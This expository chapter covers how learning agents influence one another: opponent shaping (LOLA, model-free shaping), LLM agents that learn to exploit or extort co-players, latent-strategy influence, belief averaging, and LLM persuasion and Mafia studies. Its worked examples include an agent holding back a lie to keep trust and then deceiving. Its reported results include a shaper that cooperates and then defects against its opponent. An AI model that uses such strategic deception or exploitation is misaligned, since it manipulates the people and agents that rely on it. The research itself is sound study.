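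A could protect itself by asking what B would do on the right. A truthful answer would guarantee A 3 points there. B has no reason to answer, but A could work out the answer if it knew B's payoffs and trusted B to follow them.

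## Influence on agents that learn and pass messages on

A message can affect its recipient long after the recipient has acted on it, and the recipient can pass it on to others. A message changes the recipient's *belief* if it alters what the recipient thinks is true now. It changes the recipient's *memory* if it stays in the recipient's history and affects how the recipient responds to later observations. It changes the recipient's *learning* if a training method uses the exchange to update the recipient's policy parameters. Erasing the history removes the effect on memory but not on learning. For example, a language model that reads a false claim may act on it later in the same conversation. If its developer then trains it on the transcript, the claim can affect conversations where nobody mentions it.

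### Giving up influence today

Suppose the lamp is red one day in four. A always sees its colour, and B learns it at the end of each day. B believes with probability 0.7 that A is honest and with probability 0.3 that A only wants B to press red. The robots play for two days, and the second day counts three times as much as the first.

A does in fact want red, and on the first day the lamp is green. If A says "red", B believes it and A scores 1 point. That evening B discovers the lie, so the next day it ignores A and presses green, the more likely colour. If A instead says "green" on the first day, B presses green, as it would have done without any message, and A scores nothing. But an honest sender would have said the same, so B's trust stays at 0.7. On the second day A says "red" whatever the colour, and B's belief in red becomes

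0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3) ≈ 0.53

B presses red, and A scores 3 points. B knows that A would say "red" on the last day if A wanted red, but following A's word is still B's best choice. If B's trust were below two-thirds, it would ignore the second day's "red", and A would gain nothing by waiting.

As with reputation in repeated cheap talk, A benefits from restraint only because B remembers. If someone erased B's record overnight, A could say "red" on both days and score 4 points.

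### Shaping how another agent learns

An ordinary policy gradient improves A's policy against B as B is now. If B is learning too, A's behaviour also affects what B will be like after its next update. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes this into account. ("Opponent" here means any other agent, including a partner.) LOLA chooses A's parameters θ_A to raise the reward A can expect after B has taken one learning step:

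V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), where Δθ_B = η ∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B)

V_A and V_B are the agents' expected total rewards, ∇_B is the gradient with respect to B's parameters, and η is the size of B's step. If the step is small, A's reward after it is approximately

V_A(θ_A, θ_B) + (Δθ_B)ᵀ ∇_B V_A

Since Δθ_B depends on θ_A, A can differentiate through B's update. Treating ∇_B V_A as fixed, this gives

change in θ_A = δ ∇_A V_A + δη (∇_B V_A)ᵀ ∇_A ∇_B V_B

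where δ is the size of A's own step. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second combines how much A would gain from a change in B's parameters with how A's parameters affect the direction in which B learns.

For example, suppose A sends an honest message with probability x, and B acts on it with probability y. If B acts on an honest message, both agents gain 0.5 points. If B acts on a dishonest one, A gains 1.5 and B loses 0.5. The expected payoffs are V_A = y(1.5 − x) and V_B = y(x − 0.5). If x is 0.5 and y is 0.2, the ordinary gradient for A's honesty is −0.2, so A becomes less honest. With η = 0.5, LOLA adds 0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and the total of 0.3 makes A more honest. But if B acts on 80% of A's messages, the total is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, so A becomes less honest and exploits B's trust.

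Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. The table shows average rewards per round when the agents could calculate the gradients exactly.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
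| Two LOLA learners | −1.04 | −1.04 |

In a separate set of 50 runs, LOLA learners playing each other learned *tit-for-tat* (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. A more elaborate version assumed that the other agent was using LOLA. When it played a LOLA learner, both agents were slightly worse off.

LOLA requires the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them. In a coin-collecting game where taking a coin of the other agent's colour hurts that agent, LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour. LOLA also requires information about how the other agent learns, and it accounts for only that agent's next update.

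Later methods avoid some of these requirements. In *model-free opponent shaping*, an agent plays through several of the other agent's updates and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most over the whole period. Another method, *Advantage Alignment*, changes the advantage used in an agent's policy gradient. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents is

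A's new advantage = A's advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of A's past advantages) × B's advantage

where β is a weight and γ is the discount factor. If the game has gone better than expected for A, the extra term favours actions that help B. If it has gone worse, the term favours actions that hurt B. The method also works with more than two agents.

#### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied model-free shaping to copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. An ordinary learner updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five games, and its prompt included a count of all outcomes so far. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

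| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if they coordinate on the riskier option, and the shaper led its partner to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated enough at first to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually defected more. The opponent ended up with a policy that earned it less than always defecting, which would have earned at least 1 point per round. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current game did not have the same effect. The agents could only choose moves, though, so the experiment doesn't show how free-text messages would affect another model's learning.

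Shaping can also work through memory. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that could see the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple, randomly chosen strategies, without being told which kind of player they faced. They learned to identify an opponent from its moves and adapt within a game, while their parameters stayed fixed during play.

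This ability made them exploitable. When the researchers froze one such agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating on unequal terms. But when two extorters trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative. Agents trained on the full mixture of opponents also learned to cooperate, but they defected if the researchers told them which opponent they faced or removed the simple strategies from training. In both cases the agents had less need to learn from their opponents' moves, so opponents had less to influence.

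### Learning how a partner adapts

An agent that doesn't know a partner's learning rule can still learn how the partner tends to change between meetings. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes without an obvious reason. The driver behind slows down the first time but drives around the car the next time. If the car had first earned the driver's trust, it would have more influence when it needed to slow traffic.

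Their method, LILI, describes the partner's strategy in meeting i by a short list of numbers, zⁱ. The strategy is *latent*, meaning that the agent can't observe it directly. It changes according to

zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f(· | zⁱ, τⁱ)

where τⁱ is what happened during meeting i. One network predicts the next strategy from τⁱ. Another uses this prediction to reconstruct what the agent will see and earn next time, which trains both networks without anyone labelling the strategies. The agent then chooses its actions to maximise its reward over all future meetings, so it can accept a worse result now if this leads its partner to a better strategy.

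Xie and colleagues tested LILI on a robot playing air hockey. Its opponent always aimed away from where the robot had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for an ordinary reinforcement learner. The robot also earned a bonus for blocking on the left, and it got the opponent to shoot left 41% of the time. The opponent could have shot left at most about half the time, since it never aimed at the same place twice in a row. A version that considered only the current shot faced left, middle and right shots equally often. The full method proved too brittle to use against people.

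Later work deals with partners who are harder to predict. *RILI* (2022) trains an agent with partners whose way of adapting can change without warning. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports that its method kept influencing simulated people in cases where a latent-strategy method lost its influence. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) groups partners into types and trains an agent to adapt to each type rather than to change its partners.

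*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) is the closest to the two-day example. It models a driver who repeatedly meets a robot car when changing lanes. The driver has a strategy that changes quickly and a belief about the robot that changes slowly. The belief affects the driver's actions only through the strategy, so the robot gets only indirect evidence of the belief. Unlike methods that maximise total influence, BAIT balances influence against the driver's trust. These methods mostly concern movement in driving and simple robot tasks, so they give little evidence about influence through language.

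### How one report becomes several

When B passes on what A told it, A's output is B's observation, and B's output is the next agent's observation. Suppose A's 80% accurate camera reads the lamp as red, and A tells B and C, which have no other evidence. Both then tell D. D should believe the lamp is red with probability 0.8, because both reports come from one camera reading. If D treats them as independent readings, it multiplies the odds by 4 twice and reaches 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If A also tells D directly, the odds become 64 to 1, or 0.98. D is overconfident because it assumes that the reports' errors are independent, even though no agent has lied and each report is as reliable as D thinks it is.

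Exact Bayesian agents avoid counting the same evidence twice by keeping track of what they have already counted. This is difficult in a large group because an agent would need to know the whole route by which each report reached it. A language model agent can also make a claim look like a new observation by rewording it.

### Averaging and long-run influence

A simpler model, associated with the statistician Morris DeGroot, assumes that agents repeatedly average their beliefs:

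agent i's new belief = Σ w_ij × agent j's old belief

The weight w_ij is how much agent i listens to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose three robots, A, B and C, have equally good cameras. A's camera reads red and B's and C's read green, so their beliefs in red are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. A gives its own belief a weight of 0.8 and C's a weight of 0.2. B gives equal weight to itself and A, and C gives equal weight to itself and B.

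| Round | A's belief in red | B's belief in red | C's belief in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Long run | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

An agent's *long-run influence* is the share of its starting belief that ends up in the consensus. These shares add up to 1 and satisfy

influence of j = Σ (influence of i) × w_ij

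An agent is therefore influential if influential agents listen to it, and the weight it gives its own belief also counts. Here A's influence is 5/9, and B and C have 2/9 each. The consensus is 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.53, so the group concludes that red is slightly more likely than not, although the correct belief given all three readings is 0.2.

A has more influence only because it gives its own view more weight than the others give theirs. If A gave itself a weight of 0.5, like the others, all three would have equal influence and the consensus would be 0.4. Even this is too high, because averaging doesn't combine independent evidence properly. The agents also count A's first report repeatedly as it passes to B, then to C and back to A.

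### Which model determines a group's consensus

The averaging model takes the weights as given. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some language models have more influence than others by using a game in which message content could not matter. Each of 24 agents had a memory of 20 five-letter strings such as "fmhja". At each step, one randomly chosen agent said a string, and another agent added that string to its memory and dropped its oldest entry. The prompt did not mention rewards or a goal of agreement.

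Each group had eight agents from each of three models in the same family. At the start, every agent's memory was full of its own model's string. The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini. In every family, the strongest model's string won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest's. In groups of 12 strong and 12 weaker agents, the stronger model won 67% of trials for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, with no clear leader.

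Since the strings were meaningless and the starting groups were equal in size, neither better arguments nor an initial majority can explain these results. Minegishi and colleagues explain them by how strongly each model repeats the majority of what it remembers. If a string fills a share m of an agent's memory, the agent says it with probability

m × [1 + w × (m − Σ m_l²)]

where the sum runs over the shares of all the strings. They call w the model's *assertion strength*. An agent with w = 0 says each string as often as it appears in memory. If every agent did this, no string would have an advantage, and each model would win a third of the time. With two strings and a 60% majority in memory, an agent says the majority string 60% of the time at w = 0 and 77% of the time at w = 3.44.

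| Family | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

A model with a high w resembles robot A in the averaging example, because a few contrary messages do little to change its output. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models have a higher w because they follow patterns in their context more consistently. However, they estimated w from the same games whose results it is meant to explain. Their account also fits poorly with the 7–9% of trials that the smallest model won, where the larger models repeated its string once it had spread.

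### Direct and repeated persuasion

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations of social networks with 18 to 42 agents. The simulations covered five networks, four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5) and 55 policy statements, such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections". One agent argued for the statement, and in half of the simulations a second agent argued against it. The others could post, comment, repost or do nothing. After each of ten rounds, the researchers took the probabilities each agent gave to seven answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and used them to calculate its belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

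The researchers then estimated how an agent's belief changed with each additional post it saw. They made separate estimates for posts that came directly from a persuader and posts that arrived through another agent on the persuader's side. The table gives the range of these estimates across the four models when two persuaders competed.

| Post | Change in belief per post |
|---|---|
| Directly from the agent arguing for | +0.0025 to +0.0055 |
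| Directly from the agent arguing against | −0.0037 to −0.0069 |
| Passed on, arguing for | −0.0003 to +0.0005 |
| Passed on, arguing against | −0.0004 to −0.0053 |

By the paper's estimate, direct posts produced a total shift of 0.16 to 0.26 in favour and 0.22 to 0.32 against over ten rounds. Posts passed on by others had less effect, except with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where opposing posts had about the same effect whether direct or passed on. Agents that were not instructed to persuade anyone therefore seem to have spread a persuader's influence.

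The consistent difference in direction between the two sides is evidence that content mattered, since a general tendency to agree more after every post would have shifted belief in the same direction. But these results are associations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to agents. An agent's place in the network determined both its starting belief and much of what it saw. The figures also can't show whether an agent that passed on a post added a new argument or only repeated the old one. Message-replacement tests could separate these effects.

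With only one persuader, agents' beliefs generally moved towards the persuader's position, but the number of posts an agent saw barely predicted how its belief changed. More than half of the GPT-4o agents moved substantially towards that position and ended up agreeing with it. No agent in these simulations started with instructions to disagree, so some of the movement may reflect a readiness to go along with the only position presented. When two persuaders competed, average beliefs ended close to the answers each model had given without discussion. Agents rarely expressed these changes in their own posts, with only 0.18% of messages stating a reversal of opinion and 12.4% softening one.

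### Speaking at once or in turn

The order in which agents speak can determine whether their agreement is informative. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) analyses 7,416 games of Mafia played by groups of 8 to 100 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. A few players are mafia and know who the others are, while the citizens know only their own role. Each day the group votes out one player, and each night the mafia eliminate a citizen. If the group chose at random, its chance of voting out a mafia member would equal the mafia's share of the surviving players.

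The researchers compared three rules. Under *broadcast*, all players write their statements before reading anyone else's. Under *turn-taking*, each player reads the earlier statements first. Under *silence*, nobody speaks. Citizens did better with broadcast than with silence in all nine combinations of group size and mafia size tested. With 46 players, five of them mafia, citizens won 70% of games with broadcast and 29% with silence. Turn-taking allowed the same number of statements as broadcast, but citizens did worse with it than with broadcast in seven of the nine combinations, and better than with silence in only three.

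One player received at least three-quarters of the votes on about 13% of days with broadcast and 14% with turn-taking. Under broadcast, that player was a mafia member 2.53 times as often as expected by chance, compared with only 1.08 times under turn-taking. A large majority was therefore much weaker evidence that a player was mafia when players had heard one another first. Under turn-taking, citizens claimed to be citizens 0.5% of the time if nobody had yet done so that day, and 41% of the time after someone had. The group also voted out the first speaker 1.66 times as often as it would have if speaking order made no difference. Huang and Xiao estimate that these large majorities account for about two-fifths of turn-taking's disadvantage in accuracy.

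Talking didn't always help the citizens. In groups of 70, where each player could read only eight statements a day, they won 10 of 40 games, compared with 16 of 40 when players were silent.

#### Notes passed from game to game

After each game, the agents saw everyone's role and rewrote private notes on strategy, which they took into the next game. The model's parameters never changed, so earlier games could influence later ones only through these notes.

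In the players' first broadcast games, before they had any notes, 91% of citizens announced that they were citizens, but only 30% of mafia did. Players could so suspect anyone who didn't make the claim, and their first vote found a mafia member three times as often as chance. In the second and third games, only 21% of citizens made the announcement, and the clue soon lost most of its value. When players took turns speaking, the clue didn't help even at the start, because mafia members who spoke later copied the claim.

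Huang and Xiao tested the notes themselves by giving different sets to groups of 16 players with the same role assignments. With blank notes, the citizens won 31 of 40 broadcast games. They did worse with each of six sets of notes written over 60 games, though one of the differences was too small to be statistically clear. All six sets, including those from groups that had never been allowed to speak, made citizens less likely to announce their role.

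The advice in the notes only partly explains the change. Most groups didn't write anything about the announcements until long after they had stopped making them. Even in the second game, citizens whose notes didn't mention announcements made them only 19% of the time. Having notes of any kind may have changed how the model played. The content also had some effect, because citizens whose notes advised them to announce their role did so 79% of the time.
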